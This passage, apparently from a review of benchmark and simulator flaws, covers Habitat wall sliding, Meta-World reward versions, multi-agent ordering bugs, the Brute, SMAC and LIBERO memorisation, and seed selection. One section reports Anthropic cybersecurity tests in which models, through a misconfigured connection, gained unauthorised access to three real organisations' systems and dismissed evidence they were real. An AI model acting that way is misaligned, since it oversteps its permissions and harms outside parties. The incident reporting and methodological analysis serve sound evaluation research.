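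METR (2026) reports that the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The new figure for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, was 11 hours and 59 minutes, so the old one was at most about 15 hours. METR replaced the old figure on 3 March, 11 days after publishing it, and added a line to the list of updates on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It published a detailed explanation on 20 March.

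The error was small compared with the stated uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction. Even with the corrected method, better results on short tasks can lower the estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have become steeper. The code does what METR intended, and METR treats this behavior as a limitation of the statistical model it chose.

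### Security tests with an open connection

Setup faults can also affect systems outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which a model had to find a secret on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

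Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew about the connection, and Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding between them. Leaving later commits in SWE-bench was the same kind of mistake, in that the designers believed the model couldn't access something that it could. Such mistakes can also spoil the measurement. In some runs the model had trouble reaching the intended target, so a failure there would have been weak evidence about its hacking ability.

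This case differs from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the test environment was working as designed.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

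Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models seemed to believe the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended.

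## Experiments that change one detail of the simulator

The corrected scores for Sakana AI's kernels and for the coding agents that Cursor tested each reflected several changes at once. To measure how much a single detail affects a score, researchers can keep the agent, training method and tasks the same, change only that detail, run the test again and compare the results.

Researchers can change the detail for an agent that is already trained, or train a new agent under each setting. Suppose a switch controls the detail, and score(on, off) is the score of an agent trained with the switch on and tested with it off. Testing one trained agent both ways compares score(on, on) with score(on, off), which measures how much that agent relies on the switch being on. Training a new agent for each setting compares score(on, on) with score(off, off), which measures how much the training method relies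 on it. The two results can differ a lot, because an agent that can't use a shortcut in training may learn to do without it.

### Sliding along walls in Habitat

In Habitat, a virtual robot moves through 3D scans of real homes and other buildings. By default, a robot that hits a wall slides along it, whereas a real robot with bump sensors stops. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether agents that do well in Habitat also do well on a real robot, and found that sliding made a large difference.

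They placed cardboard boxes in a lab room in three arrangements, scanned each arrangement and loaded the scans into Habitat. A small wheeled robot called LoCoBot then made the same trips as its simulated copy. Both received camera images and the distance and direction to the goal. They could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 cm or stop, and they succeeded if they stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

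Kadian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train nine agents that differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. Each agent made five trips, three times each, in each of the three arrangements, for a total of 405 real trips and about 40 hours of robot time. The agents did not change after training, so any difference between tests came from the test conditions.

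Besides the success rate, the researchers measured success weighted by path length (SPL), which is the average score over all trips. A failed trip scores 0 and a successful one scores ℓ / max(p, ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the distance the agent travelled.

To measure how well the simulator predicts reality, they defined the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If agent i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents, then

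SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value of 1 means robot scores rise in a straight line with simulator scores, and a value near 0 means a better simulator score is almost no help in predicting a better robot score.

With sliding on, as in the public 2019 Habitat Challenge competition, the SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. All but one of the agents succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, but their success on the robot varied widely. When the agents were ranked by SPL, nine of the 36 pairs changed order between the simulator and the robot.

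Sliding helped agents in two ways. An agent that steered into a wall kept moving when a real robot would have stopped. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through an obstacle. An agent could therefore cut a corner through space it could not occupy, and SPL counted the shorter distance.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best predictions came with sliding off and no movement error. The challenge settings had no movement error either, so sliding was the only difference between the two. With it off, the SRCC rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of pairs that changed order fell from nine to five. Four of the nine agents show what happened to SPL:

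| Sensor and training | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained without sliding | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth estimated from colour images, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Colour camera, trained without sliding | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

With sliding on, the first three agents look equally good in the simulator, although one of them is clearly better on the robot. Turning sliding off did not make every score more accurate, since the third agent's simulator score went from much too high to much too low.

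Agents benefited from sliding even if they had trained without it. Six of the nine had trained that way, and their average SPL on a standard set of trips through other scanned buildings fell from 0.63 to 0.46 when sliding was turned off. The average for the three that had trained with sliding fell further, from 0.61 to 0.34. This suggests that they had learned to exploit sliding, but they had also trained without movement error, which may explain part of the difference.

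With only nine agents, the correlation estimates are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the coefficient of 0.18, and about 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same agents and room they used to report the improvement. The coefficient was sensitive to other details too, and fell by 23% when they deleted 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces. The case against sliding is nevertheless strong, because the physical explanation is clear and doesn't depend on the correlation.

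The organisers of the next Habitat Challenge switched sliding off. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) cites the experiment as the reason. But sliding stayed on by default in Habitat itself, so anyone who didn't change the setting continued to train and test agents with it.

### A navigation method that left sliding on

One such case affected a claim about what reinforcement learning can achieve without help. In image-goal navigation, the agent receives a photograph taken at its destination and has to find that spot. It must avoid obstacles and compare the photograph with what it sees to work out which way to go.

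DEBiT, one of the leading methods, learns this comparison in advance from pairs of images with known camera positions, then learns to navigate by reinforcement learning. FGPrompt, a rival method with a much smaller network, learns everything by reinforcement learning. Its published success rate was 92%, against 94% for DEBiT, which suggested that the pre-training was nearly unnecessary and that a network could learn to judge a camera's position just from being rewarded for arriving.

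Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked the code of six navigation projects. Five switched sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, had a configuration file that would have done so, but its code did not appear to use that file. Monaci and colleagues installed FGPrompt, followed its instructions and confirmed that sliding was on in both training and testing.

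They then trained several kinds of agent themselves under identical conditions, with 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings, and tested them in 14 others. The architecture that matched FGPrompt succeeded 83.6% of the time when they trained and tested it with sliding on, but 31.7% with sliding off. DEBiT fell from 90.5% to 81.7%, so the gap between the two methods grew from 7 percentage points to 50.

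Monaci and colleagues also tested agents that had trained with sliding in a simulator without it, which separates the agents' reliance on sliding from that of the training method:

| Training | Test | FGPrompt architecture | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | Sliding on | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Sliding on | Sliding off | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Sliding on, then further training with it off | Sliding off | 65.7% | 79.6% |
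| Sliding off | Sliding off | 31.7% | 81.7% |

When sliding was removed after training, the two agents lost similar amounts, 29 and 31 points. That test alone would have suggested that sliding hardly affected the comparison. A large difference appeared only when the agents were trained without sliding. DEBiT learned to manage, while the other architecture did much worse than if it had trained with sliding and then lost it.

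Monaci and colleagues think this happens because an untrained agent without sliding keeps getting stuck. It seldom reaches the last few metres of a trip, so it rarely sees the goal and gets little practice at comparing the photograph with its surroundings. A separate test supports this explanation. They froze the part of each network that processes images and trained a small additional network to estimate the camera's position from its output. For the FGPrompt architecture, the estimate was within 1 metre and 10 degrees in 18.4% of cases after training with sliding, and in 12.5% after training without it. The sliding setting therefore affected how well the agent learned to interpret images, as well as how it moved. DEBiT already had this skill from pre-training.

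They concluded that sliding was the main reason for the recent success of small networks trained by reinforcement learning alone. They know of no simple way to match pre-trained agents without sliding, and consider pre-training essential. Their results are a little more encouraging than that, because they show that sliding can be useful in training even if it doesn't belong in the test. The agent that scored 65.7% without sliding had learned by reinforcement learning alone, first with sliding and then without. It scored 16 points below DEBiT, but twice as high as the agent that had never used sliding.

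Sliding also hid a difference between designs. FGPrompt rearranges small patches of the image before processing them. With sliding on, agents scored 83.6% with this step and 83.2% without it. With sliding off, which makes the environment harder, they scored 31.7% with the step and 44.6% without it, so the step may have been harmful there.

### Two reward functions under one name

Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or putting an object in its place. The test score is the percentage of attempts that succeed, but during training the agent learns from a reward that gives credit for partial progress. In the original version of this reward, V1, the reward for one task could reach about 1,200 per time step. The developers later replaced V1 with V2, in which rewards for all tasks lie between 0 and 10.

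*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include three of the benchmark's creators, reports that the old version, V1, was overwritten without documentation of the change. Researchers then compared methods trained with V1 to methods trained with V2. The mistake was easy to make because both sets of results were success rates on tasks with the same names.

McLean and colleagues reran the methods with both reward functions, using ten seeds each. One of the comparisons they checked comes from the paper that introduced a method called MOORE. These are the success rates for agents that learn ten tasks at once:

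| Method | Published comparison | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

The published result for Soft Modularization used the V1 reward function and the result for MOORE used V2, so MOORE appeared to lead by 17 points. When both methods used the same reward function, Soft Modularization led by 10 points with V1 and by about 2 with V2. The two methods that did best with V2, Soft Modularization and PCGrad, date from 2020, so some of the progress that later papers reported looks doubtful.

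The result for all 50 tasks is less clear. MOORE's published lead was 12 points, and in the main rerun the two methods were within a point of each other with either reward function. But McLean and colleagues give two different V2 scores for MOORE, 65.3% in one table and 72.0% in another. The higher score would put MOORE 6 points ahead.

On ten tasks, switching from V1 to V2 added 14 points for Soft Modularization, 22 for MOORE and 47 for PaCo, so no simple conversion would have made the old scores comparable. These methods train a network to predict future reward, and McLean and colleagues suggest that this is harder when some tasks give much larger rewards than others. In one method they examined closely, the prediction errors were much smaller with V2.

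The results were different for methods that train an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks. MAML did about equally well with both versions of the reward function. RL² did much worse with V1, probably because it takes the raw reward as one of its inputs. Someone who tested only one of these two methods could have concluded that the reward function hardly mattered or that it mattered a great deal, depending on which one they tested.

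One published result remains unexplained. The PCGrad paper reported 90% on the ten tasks, but the rerun with V1 gave 70.5%, close to what another group had found. McLean and colleagues think the original researchers used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists. If they are right, nobody can run the comparison needed to confirm it.

Some researchers had avoided the problem by stating which version they used, as Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) did in *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*. The new release of Meta-World offers both reward functions under explicit version names.

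### The order of events in multi-agent environments

In environments with several agents, the agents usually choose their actions at the same time, but the program carries out those actions one after another, in an order that few people think about. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) describes two popular environments in which this order caused problems.

In the first, called pursuit, eight pursuers on a grid try to surround 30 evaders that move at random. Each pursuer that helps surround an evader earns 5 points. The program moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and then checked for captures. Pursuers could surround an evader and earn nothing because it stepped away before the check, so their reward depended partly on the evader's random move.

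Swapping two lines of code put the check before the evaders' move. Terry and colleagues trained agents four times with each order. The agents trained without the random part of the reward did better every time and collected 22.03% more reward on average. With a different learning method, the gain was 16.12%.

Terry and colleagues attribute the gain to better learning, since the reward now depends on what the pursuers did. Some of the gain could also come from how the reward is counted, because a pursuer that plays exactly as before may earn more if the check comes before the evader can escape. Scoring both sets of agents under the same rule would separate the two effects.

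Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) don't consider it a bug that the evaders move second, because real targets also move. The defect was in how the program assigned credit, and it made the agents look less capable than they could have been. *PettingZoo*, their paper on a library of multi-agent environments, explains why such defects are hard to see. Most software adds up an agent's reward from all sources and returns a single number, so nobody can tell which part came from the agent's own move.

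The second environment, Cleanup, tests cooperation. Agents earn points by collecting apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans the river. An agent cleans by firing a beam up to five tiles long, which passes over clean tiles and stops at the first dirty one.

Suppose agents A and B fire in the same turn at two dirty tiles, one behind the other, and only A is positioned to reach the far tile. If B fires first, it cleans the near tile, and A's beam then passes over that tile and cleans the far one. If A fires first, its beam stops at the near tile and the far one stays dirty. The agents' positions and actions are the same in both cases, so the result depends only on which agent comes first in the program's internal list.

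That order was the same every turn. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition. The second agent also acted on an observation that was out of date by the time its beam fired. The developers had the program choose at random when two agents tried to enter the same space, but they did not do the same for the beams. Terry and colleagues write that the bug went unnoticed for years.

They explain the mechanism but give no scores from a corrected version, so the size of its effect on published results is unknown. It could matter for studies of cooperation, since an agent's place in the list might make it appear more willing to clean, or better at it. Training agents with a random firing order would test this directly.

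### A competition patched after the deadline

The CAGE 2 challenge was a competition to build agents that defend a simulated company network. The defender loses points when an attacker takes over a computer or disrupts an important server, so all scores are negative and scores closer to zero are better. Each entry faced two scripted attackers. Bline starts with the layout of the network and heads almost straight for the server, while Meander has to explore.

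Entries closed on 18 July 2022. In August the organisers fixed two bugs. One had made an attack fail on two of the computers, and the other had made it look to the defender, at the start of each episode, as if the attacker had already scanned every machine. The winning agent had trained and competed with both bugs in place.

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, wanted to use the winner as a baseline for experiments of their own but could not reproduce its scores in the patched version. They then trained it in the competition version and got the published scores back, which ruled out a mistake in their own training as the cause. With 15 training runs in the patched version, the average scores for episodes of 100 steps were:

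| Attacker | Competition version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Bline | −13.76 | −15.99 |
| Meander | −16.60 | −17.00 |

Losses to Bline grew by 16%, while losses to Meander hardly changed. In shorter, 30-step episodes, losses to Bline grew by 22%. One of the bugs had made an attack fail, so the competition version was plausibly easier to defend. But Bates and colleagues tested the two fixes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. They also retrained only the winner. The other entries would probably have lost points too, and it is unknown whether the final ranking would have changed.

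The bugs may also have affected conclusions about training methods. Earlier work on the unpatched challenge found that agents did better against Bline when they received an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations. Bates and colleagues found no such benefit in the patched version. They mention the bug fixes as a possible reason, but their agent also had a better way of placing decoys, which could have made exploration less useful.

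### Noise, bundled changes and design choices

Two agents trained in the same way can get very different scores, as they did in *Q\*bert*. If scores from repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2). Averaging ten runs in each condition reduces this to about 4.5. Running more test episodes doesn't reduce this noise, because it only measures the same two agents more precisely.

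Monaci and colleagues give one success rate for each kind of agent and setting. The FGPrompt architecture's 52-point drop is too large for noise to explain. Noise could explain DEBiT's 9-point drop, although its success rate fell by a similar amount, from 90.8% to 83.7%, when they retrained it with a different memory network. The 13-point difference between agents with and without rearranged image patches could also be chance. In pursuit, the changed version won all four comparisons, which would happen one time in 16 if the change had no effect.

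Testing finished agents avoids training noise but puts them in conditions they weren't trained for. DEBiT scored 59.5% when sliding was turned off only at test time and 81.7% when it was also off during training. The lower score reflects the mismatch between training and testing more than the method's capability. For a claim about a particular agent, such as one that a company plans to install on a robot, testing the finished agent is still more relevant.

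An experiment meant to change one detail can also change several. The CAGE 2 patch had two fixes, and Meta-World's developers rewrote the rewards for 50 tasks. Even the sliding switch affects how an agent moves, how Habitat measures its path and what the agent sees in training. The experiments measure the combined effect, which may differ for another agent or another version of the simulator.

Whether a changed setting was a bug is a separate question. The Cleanup firing order and the two CAGE 2 faults were clearly bugs. The mistake in Meta-World was replacing one reward function with another under the same name, though neither function was itself a bug.

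Sliding in Habitat was a design choice, not strictly a bug. Batra and colleagues note that it is common in video game engines because it gives human players smooth control, and that several other simulators for robot research also had it on by default. Kadian and colleagues had a robot to compare with, so they could show that sliding was a bad choice for predicting robot performance. Without such a comparison, an experiment of this kind shows that a score depends on a setting but not which setting is right.

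FGPrompt's use of sliding is more ambiguous. The unused configuration file may mean that FGPrompt's developers intended to switch sliding off and failed, which would make the sliding an implementation bug in their own code. They may equally have kept the default on purpose or never thought about it.

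## Fixed seeds and agents that memorise

Even with accurate physics and a correct grader, an agent can score well because the test contains nothing unexpected. This happens in three ways, each of which undermines a different claim.

In a deterministic environment, every episode starts the same way and the same actions always have the same results. An agent can then win by repeating a memorised sequence of actions, so a high score is no evidence that it perceives its surroundings and reacts to them. With seed leakage, episodes vary, but some test episodes also appeared in training, so the score is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar levels or starting positions. Researchers may also run many seeds and publish only the best result, which shows what the method can achieve but overstates its typical performance.

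These problems can come from a bug, such as reset code that gives every episode the same seed. More often, someone chose the fixed starts deliberately because they make results easy to repeat.

### The Brute

An open-loop policy plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it observes, while a closed-loop policy reacts to its observations. In a deterministic environment, the best open-loop policy scores as well as the best closed-loop one, because replaying the actions the closed-loop policy took in one game reproduces that game and its score.

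Researchers can test a benchmark by training two agents with the same learning method, one that sees only the number of the current time step and one that sees everything. If both score about the same, a high score can't show that an agent uses its observations.

Atari games are deterministic in the Arcade Learning Environment. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, demonstrated the consequences with a program called the Brute, which stores every game it has played as a tree of actions and results. Since a given sequence of actions always leads to the same result, the Brute needs only one attempt to learn its score. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best game so far, then replays that game, occasionally trying a random action to improve it. It also stores the screens, but they add no information in a deterministic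 game because the actions determine them.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning methods, one of which was DQN, a well-known neural network that learns from the screen. Each method trained for 50 million frames. The scores are averages over the last 100 training games:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
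| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the normal versions of *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. Machado and colleagues add that in an earlier study, which used a different procedure, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

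The *Freeway* result shows a limit of open-loop tests. A fixed sequence worth 32 points must exist, since anyone could record one of DQN's games and replay it, but the Brute failed to find one in 50 million frames. A high score from an open-loop agent shows that observations are unnecessary, but a low score may only mean that the agent searched poorly.

### Sticky actions

The columns headed "sticky actions" show the remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed. At each time step, with probability ς, the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. They recommended ς = 0.25.

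Sticky actions can disrupt a memorised sequence only when the agent changes action, because repeating the previous action otherwise makes no difference. Each change takes effect on time with probability 0.75, so a sequence with 20 changes plays out exactly as planned with probability 0.75^20 ≈ 0.003, or about once in 315 games. The agent may succeed more often than that, because in some games a late move does not prevent success. With only two changes, an exact replay happens 56% of the time, so sticky actions are a weak defence in games that need few changes of action.

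An agent that watches the screen loses much less. The average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame, and most Atari agents choose a new action only every four or five frames. If an agent chooses every four frames, the probability that a new action never takes effect is 0.25^4, or about 0.4%. The agent can also see the effect of a late move and correct for it.

The results fit this reasoning. The Brute lost between 62% and 96% of its score on the four games where it had scored more than a point or two, while DQN never lost more than 11%. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's scores dropped substantially. But the other learning method, which used hand-designed features of the screen, lost 10% to 19% in four of the five games. Either sticky actions make those games slightly harder or that method had also relied a little on determinism.

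Some earlier remedies added randomness throughout the game. OpenAI's Gym, a library of environments, made each action last for a random number of frames, during which the agent could not react. Two others changed only the start of the game. One left the agent idle for a random number of steps, from 0 to k. This creates at most k + 1 different games, each still deterministic, and has no effect in *Freeway*. The other started the agent from positions that human players had reached. Machado and colleagues write that methods like the Brute still perform well under both. They also warn that random starts leave room for exploits that need a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and name *Q\*bert* as an example. The blinking-platform exploit fits that description, since it sometimes worked despite random idle starts.

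Determinism can also favour the more fragile of two agents. Machado and colleagues reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone (2015), who tested two versions of an evolved agent on 61 games, one trained without randomness and one trained with some. The version trained without randomness did better in the unchanged games. When the researchers added mild randomness to the games, it did much worse, and the other version held up better.

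### StarCraft battles without observations

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 small battles from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side and sees only that soldier's surroundings. The agents have to cooperate against the game's built-in program, which controls the other side. Researchers use SMAC to study teamwork with incomplete information.

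Battles in SMAC always began with the same soldiers in the same places. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) suspected that agents didn't need to observe the battle. They used two leading methods, MAPPO and QMIX, to train open-loop agents, which saw only the time step and their own identity number, and closed-loop agents, which saw everything SMAC normally provides. As is usual for these methods, the learning algorithm could use the full state of the battle when training both kinds of agent, but the agents couldn't use it when they played.

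In scenario names, numbers give the size of each group and letters give the type of soldier, so in 8m_vs_9m, eight marines fight nine. Ellis and colleagues present the win rates as curves and describe the open-loop results as follows:

| Scenario | Result for open-loop agents |
|---|---|
| bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z | As good as closed-loop agents |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | High win rates, but well below closed-loop agents |
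| MMM2 | Good results with QMIX |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Good results with QMIX, no learning with MAPPO |
| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | No good policy with either method |

The split result on 2c_vs_64zg confirms that the failure of one open-loop agent is weak evidence that a scenario requires observations. Someone who had tried only MAPPO would have concluded that this scenario does.

However, the open-loop agents did have some information about enemy positions. SMAC gives every agent a list of its currently available actions, which includes attacking an enemy only if that enemy is in range. According to an appendix to the paper, the open-loop agents received this list too. Some of their wins may have depended on it, since an agent that favours attacking will wait until an enemy comes close and then fire. Repeating the test without the list would show how much it helped.

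Ellis and colleagues also studied agents trained normally with QMIX, which learns to estimate how much reward the team will collect from each point in a battle onward. They trained a new network to predict these estimates from the time step alone. Its typical error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of the battle. This supports their conclusion that SMAC has little randomness, but less directly than the win rates do, because a team that nearly always wins will have similar estimates in every battle, even if it wins by reacting to what it sees.

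SMACv2, the replacement for SMAC, randomises the soldiers and their starting positions in each episode and uses realistic sight and attack ranges for each type of soldier. The open-loop agents learned no good policy on any of the new maps. The maps are also harder, and closed-loop agents rarely won when outnumbered 23 to 20. But the open-loop agents failed even where the closed-loop agents won often, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The standard version of SMACv2 still included the list of available actions, which suggests that the list doesn't help much unless the battle is also predictable.

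### Levels that agents have already seen

Randomising an environment doesn't help if the agent trains on the same random numbers that it meets in the test. Suppose that a share f of the test seeds also appeared in training. If the agent succeeds with probability m on those seeds and g on new ones, then

reported success = f·m + (1 − f)·g

If half the test seeds were also used in training, and the agent succeeds on 95% of these and 40% of new ones, the reported success rate is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 67.5%. Anyone who knows which seeds overlap can recover the 40% rate by scoring the new seeds separately.

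Leakage can also reverse the ranking of two agents. A second agent that memorises less and generalises better might have m = 0.80 and g = 0.60. If half the seeds are familiar, it scores 70% and beats the first agent, which succeeds on only 40% of new levels. If 80% are familiar, it scores 76% and loses to the first agent, which scores 84%.

OpenAI experiments showed how many levels an agent has to train on before it scores about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. OpenAI's 2018 game CoinRun generates a different level from each seed. Researchers trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Even the agents trained on 16,000 levels did noticeably better on familiar levels. Procgen, a collection of 16 such games from 2019, gave similar results, and in some games agents needed about 10,000 training levels to close the gap. An agent can therefore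 memorise a benchmark with 50 or 100 fixed levels, so the training seeds must be separate from the test seeds. Separate seeds are still not enough if the agent and the environment share a random number generator.

### Robot arms that start in nearly the same place

Seeds can also differ while the episodes they produce are almost identical. Many recent claims about robots rely on LIBERO, a 2023 set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. It was built to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks, but has since become the usual test for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Researchers typically train a model on demonstrations of 40 tasks, divided into four suites of ten, then test it on the same tasks from 50 fixed starting arrangements per task.

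*HINT-WAM* (2026) notes that LIBERO's standard procedure generates the test arrangements separately from the demonstrations. The same start doesn't have to appear in both, so f can be zero. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the differences between training and test arrangements almost invisible to the human eye.

They changed the tasks in several ways, including moving the objects and asking for a different action or object that had also appeared in training. One of the models they tested was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. Zhou and colleagues list its standard scores, and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) lists its scores after the changes for all four suites:

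| Suite | Standard test | Objects moved | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98% | 20% | 1% |
| Object | 98% | 17% | 1% |
| Goal | 98% | 38% | 2% |
| Long | 92% | 8% | 1% |

Two other models, OpenVLA and π0, scored 98% and 92% on the Goal suite and zero once the objects had moved.

The 38% for π0.5 combines tasks where it nearly always succeeded with tasks where it failed completely. π0.5 put the cream cheese in the bowl in 98% of attempts both before and after the change, but its success rate at putting the bowl on the plate fell from 90% to zero. The model may have adapted in some tasks, or the changes may have mattered less there.

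Zhou and colleagues attribute the high scores in the standard evaluation to rote memorisation. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless text, a model made the same movements as before. It also reached for whatever object they put in the target's place. These observations show that the model was ignoring the instruction, but they don't show that it was replaying a fixed sequence of movements.

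*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models use their cameras by giving them completely black images. Success fell to nearly zero in every model tested, so the models were not open-loop policies. The test somewhat exaggerates their dependence on vision, because a black image is unlike anything in training and could confuse even a network that barely used its cameras. Training a model that sees only the time step, as Ellis and colleagues did for SMAC, would settle the question.

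Fei and colleagues also tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Starting the arm in a different pose cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, from 97.1% to 37.2%, and that of π0 from 94.2% to 6.6%. But π0 still succeeded 70.4% of the time when the object layout changed, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found that it failed completely. The results differ partly because the layout changes in *LIBERO-Plus* include adding extra objects, which π0 mostly ignored. Distance also matters, since π0 failed in Zhou and colleagues' tests once an object had moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to 0.4.

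Newer models do better under these changes, though the improvement is uneven. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall on *LIBERO-Plus*, including 96.2% with changed arm poses but only 58.4% with changed layouts. π0.5 comes second in that comparison with 85.7%, but it averages 11.0% over the eight *LIBERO-PRO* scores in the table above. The two versions of π0.5 may have had different training data. The tests also differ, since *LIBERO-Plus* includes milder changes such as new lighting, while the table covers only moved objects and changed tasks. A single robustness score therefore means little without a description of the changes tested.

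Lower scores after a change may also mean that the new task is harder. *Leap-VLA* (2026), for example, reports that success fell from 80.4% to 53.3% between the easiest and hardest of five levels of *LIBERO-Plus*. Any agent might show some of that drop, however it learned.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by making Atari games easier, or changing them in ways that shouldn't trouble a human. In one variation of *Pong*, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Earlier work had shown that agents watched that paddle to judge where the ball was. The researchers tested several types of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and had 128 people play 15 of the games in both forms. Every type of agent did worse on the variations overall, while the people adapted far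 better. The agents had trained with sticky actions, which prevented them from memorising sequences but not from learning other shortcuts.

### Publishing only the best seed

A researcher who tries several seeds and reports the highest score will usually overstate the method. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% and someone tests it with ten different seeds, 50 episodes each. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The highest of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score will be about 71%. The agent will still score about 60% on fresh seeds.

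Choosing among trained agents has a different effect, because some of them really are better. If ten training runs produce agents whose true success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best agent's true rate will be about 75%. Tests on fresh seeds will confirm that figure for that agent, but another team that trains one agent by the same method should expect 60%. For their *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments, Mhammedi and Cohan published both the average score of ten runs and the best, which was 34% higher.

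The same bias arises within a single training run. Many Atari researchers tested their agents at intervals and reported the best version's score. Machado and colleagues point out that the highest score during training is a biased estimate, and that a second, independent test of the chosen version removes the bias. But a second test doesn't show whether training was stable. In *Centipede*, one of their learning methods reached a high score early and then lost the ability. They recommend reporting the average score of the last 100 training games at fixed points in training, which would show such a collapse.

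Some robot researchers now keep the seeds they use for development separate from those they report. In *Harness VLA* (2026), the system explores each LIBERO task with seed 0, and the reported results come only from ten other seeds. *RetraQ* (2026) uses one group of starting arrangements to validate agents and a separate group of 30 per task to test them. Separating the seeds guards against choosing a lucky one, but it can't make the starting arrangements less alike.

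### When a fixed sequence is a fair solution

Determinism is not a flaw if the real task is deterministic too. The original Atari console, for example, had no source of randomness, so a deterministic simulator reproduces it faithfully, and sticky actions make the simulator less accurate. The Brute's result is valid if the claim is only that a program found a way to score 6,909 points in *Asterix*.

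Few published claims are that narrow. Researchers use Atari scores as evidence that an agent can learn to make decisions from images, and the Brute's score is not evidence of that. They also compare agents with human players, who can't repeat a long series of movements to the exact frame. A little randomness makes the scores fairer for both purposes.

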